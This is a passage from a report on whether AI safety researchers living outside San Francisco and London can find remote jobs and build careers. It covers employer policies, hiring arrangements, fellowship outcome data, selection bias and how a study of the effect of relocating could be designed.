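| **Total** | **14** | **4** | **9** | **14** | **7** | **48** |

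In those two weeks, the Warsaw engineer could have applied for one technical job without moving, a research post at Epoch AI. The Bay Area had eight technical jobs. The sample is small, though, and one employer, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, posted seven of the 48 jobs.

Around March 2023, a LessWrong user filtered the 80,000 Hours job board by city. Of 112 AI safety and policy roles, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) in London and 35 (31%) elsewhere or remote. The 2026 shares, from a different board, are 42%, 8% and 50%. Jobs may have spread to more cities since 2023, but the two boards have different criteria for listings, and the drop in San Francisco's share is small enough to be chance. The 2023 count also combined remote jobs with jobs in other cities, so it can't show whether remote jobs have become more common.

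Remote labels on job boards make remote jobs look more widely available than they are. On 11 November 2026, 80,000 Hours had 47 entries for employers in AI safety and policy, 17 of them labelled "Remote, Global". The label describes the employer, and individual jobs can have stricter location requirements. METR has the label, but its March advert for a senior research engineer listed only the Bay Area as a location. Coefficient Giving also has it, but in June 2026 Effective Altruism's jobs page listed one of its operations jobs as open only to people in the United States.

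AI Safety Careers had 504 listings in May 2026, 97 of them under *Remote AI Safety Jobs*. Nine of the first 20 remote listings were open worldwide, but two of those were calls for funding proposals and three only invited expressions of interest, which left four actual jobs. Six of the other listings required applicants to be in the United States, and one job listed as remote gave its location as Warsaw. The board also includes jobs far from safety research, such as labelling legal data for xAI by the hour.

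AI safety employers are not unusually strict about remote work for the AI industry. According to Fast AI Jobs' *Only 13% of AI Startup Jobs Are Remote. Here's Where They Hide* (2026), 13% of 28,414 open roles at AI start-ups were remote, and only 6.2% at companies building language models. The AI safety figure, eight of 48 or 17%, is close to the 13% for start-ups. Remote work has grown quickly across the whole labour market, but much of that growth is in jobs that still require living near an office. *Remote Work across Jobs, Companies, and Space* reports that the share of American job adverts allowing at least one remote day a week more than tripled from 2019 to 2025.

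### What employers allow

FAR.AI, the safety institute whose persuasion study the Warsaw engineer repeated, has an office in Berkeley but hires remotely in most countries. In its June 2026 advert, *Senior Research Engineer*, FAR.AI asked remote staff to overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours. That day runs from 6pm to 2am in Warsaw, so the engineer would work some evenings. Someone in Sydney could cover the two hours in the morning. FAR.AI wanted a recruiter to overlap for at least five hours, which would take up most evenings in Warsaw.

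Some employers offer fully or mostly remote work. Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation, advertised fully remote posts for interpretability scientists in 2026 and strongly preferred people available during US East Coast hours. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, works mostly online and brings its full team together twice a year, according to its *AI Safety Investigator*.

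Anthropic expects all staff to be in one of its offices at least 25% of the time, or about 13 weeks a year, and more for some roles. Most live in the Bay Area, but some live further away and come in for one week a month. An engineer in Denver might manage that much travel, but it might be too much for a parent of small children. Someone in Warsaw would also need permission to work in the country where the office is. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* offers relocation support to people who decide to move.

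80,000 Hours does not give OpenAI or Google DeepMind its remote label. In November, it listed 95 open roles in safety, policy and security at those two companies and Anthropic. The seven remote-labelled employers with a published number of vacancies had 52 in total. However, AI Safety Careers listed two OpenAI security engineering posts as open to remote workers within the United States, with salaries of up to $405,000.

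Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment group Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. Its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* role is only available in the Berkeley office. According to an AI-written summary on Effective Altruism's jobs page, Resolution considers remote work for engineers in exceptional cases, at lower pay.

| Post | Hub salary | Remote salary | Remote as a share |
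|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, engineer, lowest level | $236,000 | $141,000 | 60% |
| Resolution, engineer, highest level | $930,000 | $738,000 | 79% |
| 80,000 Hours, recruiter, United States | $136,000–176,000 (San Francisco) | $104,000–135,000 | 77% |
| 80,000 Hours, recruiter, elsewhere | £84,000–109,000 (London) | £72,000–94,000 | 86% |

The recruiter's pay figure comes from an August 2026 advert by 80,000 Hours, which preferred people in its office cities but accepted remote candidates. A lower salary can still be a good deal. For example, Resolution's lowest remote rate is more than three times the $42,000 budgeted earlier for a year of independent research in Warsaw.

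Employers also change where they will hire. In May 2025, BlueDot Impact strongly preferred London for a programme manager but would hire someone working from anywhere (*AI Safety Program Manager*). By November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed only the United Kingdom as BlueDot's location. That listing may be incomplete, but an old advert or a friend's arrangement isn't a reliable guide to what an employer currently allows.

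### Hiring across a border

A nonprofit in Berkeley can't simply add someone in Warsaw to its American payroll, because Polish rules govern that person's tax, social insurance and dismissal. It usually has three options:

| Arrangement | Legal employer | Pay | Protection for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local employment | The organisation, through its own legal entity in the worker's country | Salary with tax already deducted | Local employment law and the organisation's benefits |
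| Employer of record | A firm that employs the person on the organisation's behalf | Salary with tax already deducted; the organisation pays the firm a fee | Local employment law, though the job depends on the organisation continuing to pay the firm |
| Contractor | None | The worker sends invoices and pays their own tax and insurance | Mostly what the contract provides |

FAR.AI employs people directly in the United States and Singapore, and hires people elsewhere through an employer of record or as contractors, according to its 2026 advert *Research Engineer*. Some benefits go only to full-time staff in the United States.

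Small organisations may have less choice about whom they can employ. The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment operates through a fiscal sponsor that can employ only people with permission to work in the United States. Others work as contractors with "project-focused responsibilities", according to Future of Life Organizations' *Senior Technical Specialist*. The advertised pay range was $140,000 to $220,000, with benefits only for American employees.

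For a contractor, that salary is not directly comparable with an employee's. At $140,000 for 260 working days, a day is worth about $538. A contractor who bills by the day and takes 25 days' holiday and eight public holidays loses about $17,800 a year, before paying for sick leave or a pension. Contractors can also usually lose their work at shorter notice than employees.

The organisation also takes a risk when it hires a contractor. In many countries, if a contractor has one client, fixed hours and a manager, the authorities may decide that the person is an employee and bill the organisation for unpaid tax. Cautious employers therefore have a reason to give contractors separate projects, which can leave the contractors out of the team's ordinary decisions. For an applicant with the choice, an employer of record is generally the better option, unless the contractor rate is high enough to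 cover the difference.

### The argument over remote hiring

AI companies hold model weights that rivals and governments would like to steal, and an office makes it easier to control who can see what. But devices and the network provide much of the protection. *Infrastructure Engineer*, another FAR.AI advert, describes a job that involves managing staff devices centrally and controlling each person's access, including that of newcomers in other time zones and candidates on trial. FAR.AI does much of its research on models that anyone can download, so a leak would harm it less than it would harm OpenAI. Still, OpenAI evidently lets some of the people who protect its systems work from home. Security is a good reason to require presence in jobs with direct access to unreleased weights, but a weak one for most operations or policy jobs, or for research on public models.

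Training is a better argument for requiring office work. Emanuel and colleagues found that newcomers gain the most from sitting with their team, so an employer who wants to train graduates has a reason to bring them into an office, but less reason to require it of someone with 15 years' experience.

Employers also want speed. One software engineer who had looked for a remote alignment job later became more doubtful that remote work suited such organisations, reasoning that the less defined the work is, the more a team loses by having to explain everything at a distance. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, so it has reason to pay for speed. It could save $95,000 a year on each remote engineer at the lowest level, yet it reserves remote work for exceptional cases. It presumably thinks that distance would cost it more than that, though it may simply have plenty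 of money.

The main objection to requiring office work is that it selects people who can move, who aren't always the best researchers. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, an essay by someone who wanted a remote alignment job, notes that people with children, a mortgage, elderly parents or few savings may be unable to move. Someone from a wealthy family with a prestigious degree can move to Berkeley, fail and recover, while someone without either may be unable to take that risk. The essay also argues that remote jobs would give such people a reason to spend their evenings on safety research instead of practising for other companies' interviews. It acknowledges that nobody knows how many of them there are or how good they are.

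The essay also suggests that these people might move for a senior job, but not for the insecure junior job they would need first. This complicates its case, because junior staff lose the most by working remotely. The two sides disagree less about experienced people from other fields, who need to learn about AI safety but already know how to do a job. An employer could bring such a person to the office for the first two or three months, pay for their housing, and then let them work remotely from home.

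Employers could also find out how many good candidates their location rules exclude. Many already set a work test, so they could open it to all applicants, including those who would not relocate, and score the answers without knowing where each applicant lives. If few of the top 20 scorers would refuse to move, the rule excludes few good candidates. This is fair to applicants only if the employer is prepared to hire a remote candidate who does well.

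### What applicants have to show

FAR.AI's process for research engineers has included a 72-minute programming assessment, two interviews with technical staff and a paid work trial of up to a week. Candidates who can't take a week off may be able to show their ability another way. Philosophers applying to Resolution submit a short CV, a cover letter of up to 500 words and two or three references, then have an interview and take a timed work test.

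Payment for these tests can depend on where the applicant lives. Resolution pays "subject to right-to-work constraints", and *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Events Associate* lists a similar condition for its work samples and trials. The Warsaw engineer could end up unpaid for a test that a candidate in Berkeley is paid to take, so it makes sense to ask about payment before starting.

A trial from home is useful to both the applicant and the employer if the applicant works the hours they would keep in the job. If overlapping with Berkeley's working hours exhausts them within a few days, they find out before giving up another job.

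Remote managers see finished work more easily than effort, so applicants need evidence that they finish projects without supervision. The public work that supported the Warsaw engineer's grant application would also help, as would a six-month study finished on time. A referee who has managed the applicant remotely can describe what the applicant did when stuck.

Experienced people should also write to organisations that have no suitable advert. According to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they want people with many years' experience, but they may not advertise those jobs publicly. An offer to travel makes a request to work remotely easier to accept. The software engineer who went looking for a remote alignment job offered to travel about 10% of the time, mostly to the Bay Area, and to do a part-time trial outside working hours, but that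 wasn't enough, and the engineer began looking at on-site jobs. Someone in Australia who looked for remote alignment work at every job change kept ending up in industry.

### When a remote job goes wrong

The first weeks of a remote job are often the worst. If an engineer in Warsaw loses access to the computing cluster at 9am and the only person who can restore it works in Berkeley, the engineer waits until 6pm, when the Berkeley workday starts. Two such days a week would waste 40% of the first month. A remote-friendly employer will have someone awake who can fix access problems, or will bring the new person to the office until everything works.

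Managers may give remote staff the neatly defined tasks because those are easy to hand over in a message. Everyone seems satisfied, but after a year the remote researcher has had little practice at choosing problems. It helps to agree at the start on one question that the researcher will take from design to write-up.

A manager can also take longer to notice that a remote worker is struggling, unless the worker sends a weekly note about where they are stuck.

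An organisation that began online may later open an office, hire locally and schedule meetings around office staff. Employees should therefore ask for their contract to state their place of work, and contractors should ask for a notice period long enough to find other work.

Before accepting an offer, candidates can ask how many people on the immediate team work remotely, who will review their work in the first month and who pays for visits. They should also ask to speak to the last person who did the job remotely, especially if that person has left.

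## How the careers and influence of researchers outside the hubs turn out

A remote job or a grant covers the next year or two. Researchers deciding whether to stay in Warsaw or Denver also need to know whether, over the longer term, people who never relocate get jobs, publications, citations and influence over research agendas at the same rate as people of similar ability who move to a hub.

No published dataset seems to show how the careers and influence of researchers outside the hubs turn out. A study would need to follow the same people over several years, recording how good their work was at the start, where they lived and what became of them. Training programmes have application scores, and jobs and papers are mostly public, but nobody appears to have combined these with records of where people lived.

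### Papers and citations by country

The closest thing to a record of where researchers are based comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University group that tracks scientific publishing. ETO's *AI safety* gives the number of articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an organisation in each country, and how often other work cited them. It also lists highly cited articles, about a tenth of the total. The last column below gives the share of each country's articles that are on that list.

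| Country | Articles | Citations per article | Share highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 39.8 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 50.9 | 19.4% |

Australia, which has no hub, ranks above both countries that have the main hubs. But an article with nine authors in Berkeley and one in Sydney counts as Australian, and international teams tend to attract more citations, which inflates small countries' figures. India's figure is low partly because its output grew by 1,481% over the period, so most of its articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations.

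Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the most articles in the United States, with 646 averaging 90 citations, compared with 412 averaging 84 at Berkeley. However, a professor in Pittsburgh has a salary, students and nearby colleagues, and so works in very different conditions from an independent researcher in Warsaw. The counts also use a very broad definition of safety. The American figures imply about 56,000 articles worldwide, far more than the roughly 1,100 full-time people counted in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) could have written. The counts also omit non-public research, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and much of that research takes place at companies in the hubs.

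A narrower dataset, from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers 2,328 safety papers at three large machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. MATS led the most papers (48), followed by the Montréal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila ranks this high partly because the classifier was more likely to label a nonprofit or university as the lead than a company. Google DeepMind has at least one affiliated author on 107 papers. The dataset records researchers' organisations but not where they live, so a MATS paper could come from someone who stayed in Berkeley or someone who returned to Warsaw.

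### Who is central in the co-authorship network

*What holds AI safety together?*, by two social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It reports that over 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. It also measures each author's betweenness, which is how often they lie on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. Authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them changed institutions in mid-career, often between academia and industry.

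Those two percentages can't both be right if "above the 75th percentile" means a quarter of all authors. A quarter would be about 454 people, and 60% of them would be 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. The likely explanation is that most authors appear on only one paper. The co-authors of someone with one paper are all linked to each other, so no shortest chain runs through that person and their betweenness is zero. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, fewer than a quarter are above the 75th percentile, and here that group can contain at most about 300 people.

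Part of the link between changing institutions and being central exists because authors with more papers are more likely to do both. An author generally needs at least two papers in the collection to have any betweenness centrality, and someone with two papers has had more chances to list a second affiliation.

The study can't show whether place matters, because researchers can change affiliation without moving. This is true of someone who leaves the University of California, Berkeley for Anthropic, and of a Warsaw academic who takes a remote job. Being connected also doesn't mean much, since one joint paper is enough. A mentee in Buenos Aires who is ninth author on a SPAR paper would be in the network alongside its best-known professors. A connected network can also have sharp divisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*,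 found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. There could be a similar division between hubs and everywhere else, but finding it would require coding the authors' locations.

There is reason to expect that working outside the hubs affects researchers' careers and influence. *Proximity Matters* (2024), a study of collaboration among AI researchers, cites several earlier studies in which geography remained one of the main factors in who works with whom.

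The doctoral students also chose their papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and reading lists, to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. People whose work was ignored are therefore missing, so the collection can't be used to compare people who gained influence with people who didn't. One reader pointed out that MATS has contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the output of SPAR, Apart Research and similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Remote newcomers are most likely to appear on those papers. The students planned a larger collection, and said they looked at co-authorship because they were studying collaboration rather than influence.

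### From remote programmes into fellowships

The largest collection of career histories covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, whose LinkedIn profiles one analyst read by hand. Of these, 218 had been at MATS. The analyst found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp.

Some of these people evidently used a remote programme to get into a selective fellowship, but the published table doesn't separate them from those who did the remote programme afterwards. Across all programmes, 33 MATS fellows had done another fellowship beforehand and 15 did one afterwards, so perhaps two-thirds of the links lead into MATS. At least one alumnus quoted by MATS went the other way and was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp after the fellowship.

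Even if all 22 links led into MATS, they would come to only a tenth of the MATS profiles. They would also be poor evidence about remote careers, because MATS normally brings its fellows to Berkeley or London. These cases show that remote programmes can help someone get to a hub.

The analyst estimated that the LinkedIn data covered only a third to a half of alumni, because the rest hadn't listed the fellowship. Someone who left for an unrelated job has little reason to list it, while a senior researcher may have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. People are also less likely to list a part-time programme like SPAR than a prestigious one, which would hide some of the links. The missing profiles especially affect the analyst's quick, rough estimate that 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. If none of the missing alumni had stayed in the field, the true share would be between 27% and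 40%.

This analysis is much more likely to date from January 2026 than from January 2024, the date given in an audit published in 2026. The earlier date can't be right, because MATS had taken only about 220 people by then, and 218 profiles would have been nearly all of them. A reader's comment on the analysis cited 446 MATS alumni in total, which fits the analyst's estimate of coverage. The date matters because the field has changed so quickly, and a 2026 date means the profiles include people from the recent, larger cohorts.

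In a post on the EA Forum, Kairos described a "shallow retrospective" that identified around 80 people who had got full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, SPAR and Pathfinder (a scheme for university organisers). There is no total to compare this number with, and Kairos didn't say how many of the 80 had relocated. It could probably find out, since it already counts the countries its SPAR mentees live in.

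A leader of MATS has said they would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS fellow, while acknowledging many possible confounders. They are probably right, but the difference would be weak evidence about the effect of distance, because SPAR is also part-time and unpaid, while MATS is full-time, paid and more selective. It would be better to compare MATS fellows who came to Berkeley with those who didn't, but in winter 2023–24 only five of 63 took part entirely remotely, and they were presumably allowed to because they were unusually good.

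### What the training programmes measure

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research. An AI model did the first search, and the auditor then checked every figure against the original page.

| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
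| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

Every programme that discusses its counterfactual impact relies on asking participants what they would have done otherwise. As with BlueDot's 2022 course, these programmes could all have looked up the applicants they rejected, since they have their scores and contact details. ML4Good, which runs training camps, responded by publishing an assessment with its response rate and cost per outcome, and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

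The audit also separates two questions that placement figures combine: whether the participant would have got the job without the programme, and whether the employer would have found somebody equally good. If 20 remote mentees get jobs that 20 similar people would otherwise have filled, the programme has helped the mentees but added little to the field. Nobody in the audit had published anything on the employer question, which requires asking hiring managers who their second choice was.

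MATS replied that it mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, and that it matters less whether MATS is the sole cause of their careers. Its representative also said that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never released the results. The representative objected to choosing fellows by lottery because mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest applicants, and because results would take 6 to 18 months in a field that may have only a few years. An outside study would also need people who understand AI safety strategy, and they are hard to hire.

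These are fair reasons not to randomise, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already turned down, which would take nothing from mentors or fellows. MATS's emphasis on speed makes the comparison easier, since anyone can check when a person started their first job. The comparison would be most useful to someone living far from a hub if it reported results separately for people who went home afterwards.

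Another objection was that a few exceptional participants produce most of a programme's impact, and a near-miss study, which compares the last person accepted with the first rejected, leaves them out. The auditor answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable. A near-miss study would mainly help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it wouldn't settle whether the programme should exist.

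### Contacts, references and who gets hired

In early 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of about 157 replied (46%). Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together that is 78% of respondents, but the share of all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

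Selection probably explains a good part of the result. Thirty percent of respondents would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined often find another way into the field. In the next cohort, 37% of fellows said that without MATS they would most likely have spent the winter on alignment research, mostly without a mentor.

Of the MATS alumni surveyed, 63% met someone through the program they later did research with and 54% met a mentor or adviser, although 15% made none of the connections the survey asked about. One said that the community had let them develop their ideas "in ways that I never could've if I weren't in Berkeley". Another had learned most about the field from seminars, peers and conversations at parties. But 46% still wanted more research collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations, so a few months in a hub apparently gives people valuable contacts but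 not enough of them.

In its 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped their careers. They cited better research or technical skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The summary ranks connections and credentials above skill, which is true only if the last three categories are added together, for 75 mentions. MATS warns that the respondents were mostly people who chose to answer because things had gone well. The survey's other figures are hard to reconcile, since the share working at safety organisations is between 50% and 80% in the text but at least 83% for every cohort in the table.

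MATS's selection records are more informative because they cover everyone who applied. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 49 (19.6%) of the 250 applicants for summer 2026 who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. Applicants with such a referee probably also had more experience in the field, so the reference itself explains only part of the gap.

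Having a safety referee did little to predict how well people would do once accepted. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers an earlier cohort, in which mentors rated fellows with a safety referee slightly higher, 7.65 against 7.31 out of 10. Once the analysis included reviewers' scores from the application, having a safety referee added nothing to the prediction. The analysis covered only 59 fellows, all of whom had already been selected, so it can't show that references are useless for choosing among applicants. It does give some reason to doubt that applicants without a safety referee would do worse if accepted.

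Employers rely even more heavily on personal knowledge. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked directly with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they try hard to avoid hiring mistakes. References from ordinary academics counted for little, for the same reason they do with grant evaluators.

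Distance could most plausibly hold back an equally able person by leaving them without references. A researcher in Warsaw may write code as well as one in Berkeley but have nobody to vouch for it. Remote programmes may partly remedy this, since a SPAR mentor who works at a safety organisation can give the kind of reference that MATS mentors look for. The interviewees wanted mentors to fill in a standard assessment of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence, which remote programmes could adopt more easily than they could provide social events in Berkeley.

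### Careers made from elsewhere

Some people have plainly gained influence without living in San Francisco or London:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the International AI Safety Report from Montréal. The authors of the second update from the International AI Safety Report (2025) also include people at institutions in Tübingen and Oregon.
- Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, helped turn singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about how models learn, into a line of alignment research with its own organisation, Timaeus.
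- Vanessa Kosoy developed a mathematical research programme on alignment, the learning-theoretic agenda, while living in Israel.
- Steven Byrnes built up his funded research on brain-like AI from Boston.

Murfet, in Melbourne, and Kosoy, in Israel, were both MATS mentors in winter 2023–24. Mentors choose the projects, so fellows who had moved to Berkeley spent months on questions the two had set. Few people outside large companies have a more direct say over research agendas.

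The list is less informative about newcomers. Bengio was already among the most cited scientists in the world when he turned to safety, and Murfet had an established academic career in mathematics, so both had reputations that didn't depend on the hubs. Kosoy and Byrnes are closer to being independent researchers, but each published long, original work for years before many people followed it. All four chose questions that need little computing power or inside information, at least at first.

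Organising is another route. A co-founder of Kairos lists Boston as home on their EA Forum profile, and includes the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course among the programmes they completed. The profile also lists several conferences, so working outside the hubs can still involve meeting people in person. It doesn't show where the co-founder lived before.

There is less evidence about people whose careers stalled. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been applying for years to any safety job that fitted their "constraints" and was starting to doubt that they could make a difference. They didn't say what the constraints were, so location may or may not have been one of them. They had also found short grants too stressful. Another respondent had gone back to academic work on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. The Australian who kept ending up in industry is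 a clearer case of distance hindering a career.

None of these people can say what would have happened to them in a hub. A lack of skill and of funded places, which t14n blamed for giving up, also ends careers in Berkeley.

### How choice alone can produce a gap

Even if someone collected the missing data and found that people who moved to a hub got safety jobs twice as often as people who stayed, moving might have had no effect on their chances.

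Suppose 100 people outside the hubs want to work in AI safety. Forty are strong candidates with a 60% chance of getting a job, and the other 60 have a 20% chance, regardless of where they live. Strong candidates are more willing to risk moving, so 30 of the 40 move, but only 10 of the 60 do.

| | People | Get a job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers: 30 strong, 10 others | 40 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 50% |
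| Stayers: 10 strong, 50 others | 60 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 27% |

The gap is 23 percentage points, even though moving has no effect on anyone. Comparing strong candidates only with each other would remove the gap, so the study needs a measure of ability from before anybody moved.

The timing of moves makes the problem worse. Most advertised safety jobs are in an office, so some stayers will move because they have been offered a job. If eight of the 16 stayers who get jobs do this, a researcher who looks at where people live two years later will count 48 movers, 28 of them with jobs (58%), and 52 stayers, eight of them with jobs (15%). The gap nearly doubles even though moving hasn't helped anyone find a job.

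But some excellent researchers can't move for family, money or visa reasons, and they would make staying look better than it is. A count of jobs at known safety organisations would make staying look worse, because it would miss people who do good safety research elsewhere, such as at a university in Pittsburgh or a bank in Warsaw. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so the true effect could be bigger or smaller than a simple comparison suggests.

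### A study that could answer the question

The easiest way to start is to compare accepted applicants with near misses. MATS made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 programme and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. The two groups are probably similar. MATS (2026) found that application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, so the ranking of applicants near the cutoff is largely luck. A senior researcher reached a similar conclusion after re-rating 60 junior researchers, having initially rated the two best performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

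The number of people needed depends on how big a difference the study has to detect. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares working in AI safety in each group. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For shares of 30% and 40%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, so each group needs 7.85 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353 people.

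| Share in safety work | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% against 50% | about 90 |
| 30% against 40% | about 350 |
| 30% against 35% | about 1,370 |

A study of a single MATS cohort could therefore detect only a very large effect, of roughly 20 points. Finding 350 near misses would require the waiting lists of about six cohorts, or a joint study by several programmes. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 7,022 completed applications over five cohorts, but most were far from the admission cutoff.

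Reapplications further raise the number of people the study needs. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, so some near misses will get in later. If a quarter of them did, and gained as much as everyone else, a real 10-point gap would shrink to 7.5 points and the study would need about 640 people per group. Researchers should still keep those people in the near-miss group, because removing them would exclude its most persistent applicants.

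This comparison measures the effect of the whole fellowship, including the mentor, the stipend and the stay in a hub. Isolating the effect of location would require comparing people who moved with people who stayed. Researchers could take everyone who lived outside the hubs when they applied to a programme, match those with similar scores and experience, and record where each person lived a year later. They would count only the jobs and papers that came after that date. People who moved to take up a job belong in a separate group from those who moved to look for one. Researchers could also briefly survey those who stayed about whether they had wanted to move, to avoid mistaking a visa refusal for a lack of ambition.

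Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as confidence or savings, but a lottery could. Kairos expected SPAR to take well over 500 mentees in a round, most of whom live outside the hubs. If a funder paid for 90 randomly chosen mentees out of 500 to spend two months in Berkeley or London, comparing them with the other 410 would detect a rise from 30% to about 46% in the share working on safety. Nobody would lose a place they would otherwise have had. The result would apply only to a two-month stay, and a permanent move might have a larger effect.

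Jobs are the easiest outcome to count. Publications take time. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 203 of the 295 listed fellows from cohorts 5 to 8 (69%) had published something since the program, compared with 12 of 87 (14%) in cohort 9, which had finished more recently. Comparisons between researchers who moved to a hub and those who didn't should therefore give both groups the same number of months to publish. Citations are so uneven that one famous paper can determine a group's average, so it's better to count how many people have written a paper in the most-cited tenth for its year.

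Influence over agendas is harder to measure, but some of it is visible. The study could record who later becomes a mentor, reviews grant applications, or helps write documents that set research priorities. It could also ask a panel to trace where the ideas behind a sample of new projects came from, without telling the panel where anyone lives. Programmes should choose these measures in advance, and whoever looks up the outcomes shouldn't know who was accepted.

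Searching the public records of 700 people would take about nine weeks of full-time work, at half an hour per person. Paying each of them $50 to answer a few questions about where they have lived would cost at most $35,000, less than a typical grant to one researcher. Programmes collected application scores to choose participants, so they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the scores in a study. They could ask for consent on future application forms.

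If a programme followed 60 researchers who moved to a hub and 60 who didn't, and found no statistically significant difference, remote researchers might take that as proof that place doesn't matter. But with groups this small, the study would miss a real gap of 10 percentage points about four times out of five.

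## Choosing whether to move, visit or stay

People have to decide where to live without waiting for a study like that. Research on distance in other sciences gives them some guidance, and they can test much of what it leaves uncertain by visiting for a few weeks.

### The case for moving

In a hub, useful meetings happen without anyone arranging them. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) gives the example of Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who met while taking turns at a photocopier and later published the 2005 paper that showed the promise of mRNA vaccines. The story is true, but it is weak evidence because nobody records the chance meetings that lead to nothing.

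People also trust newcomers more readily after meeting them. Someone who spent a summer in Berkeley around 2022 found that running into a senior researcher in a shared office counted as an introduction, because the visitor had already been approved to use the office. The same person had planned to become an alignment researcher, and learned only by talking to people that the main groups worked from incompatible assumptions. Newcomers also get quicker feedback, as the retailer's engineers did when they sat with their teams.

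Moving also makes it easier to change employers. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* points out that a career that depends on one local organisation is very risky. In the two-week count of job adverts, 20 of the 48 jobs were in the Bay Area, so someone whose contract ends there can look for another job without moving again.

Oliver Habryka started the team that revived LessWrong, the field's main online forum, in 2017 because he thought the failing website was holding its community back. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka (2021) wrote that making the website go well "no longer seems sufficient". His team had already opened an office in the Bay Area and run a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people. It was hiring someone to help build a campus, and required that person to be in Berkeley full-time.

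Habryka said he had once expected the online part to achieve much more by itself. He came to think that the field would have to respond to fast-moving crises and negotiate over very high stakes as well as do good research, and that a campus would let people talk in much greater depth. The team ran shared offices until early 2023, then turned a Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, into the campus where it now hosts conferences.

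Few people know better than Habryka what a forum can and can't do, but he was describing what the field needs and did not measure how much a campus helps each person who moves near it. His team also kept the forum running, so it evidently saw the forum and the campus as complements.

### What distance does to research

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over several. They used about 20 million papers published since 1960 and 4 million patents filed since 1976. For each one they calculated a disruption score, which depends on what later authors cited:

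D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point and stopped citing what came before it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017. Lin and colleagues counted any paper with a score above zero as disruptive.

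| Chance of a disruptive result | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Team in one city | 28% | 67% |
| Team more than 600 km apart | 22% | 55% |
| Team in one city, after adjustment | 20.4% | 58.2% |
| Team in more than one city, after adjustment | 19.5% | 56.5% |

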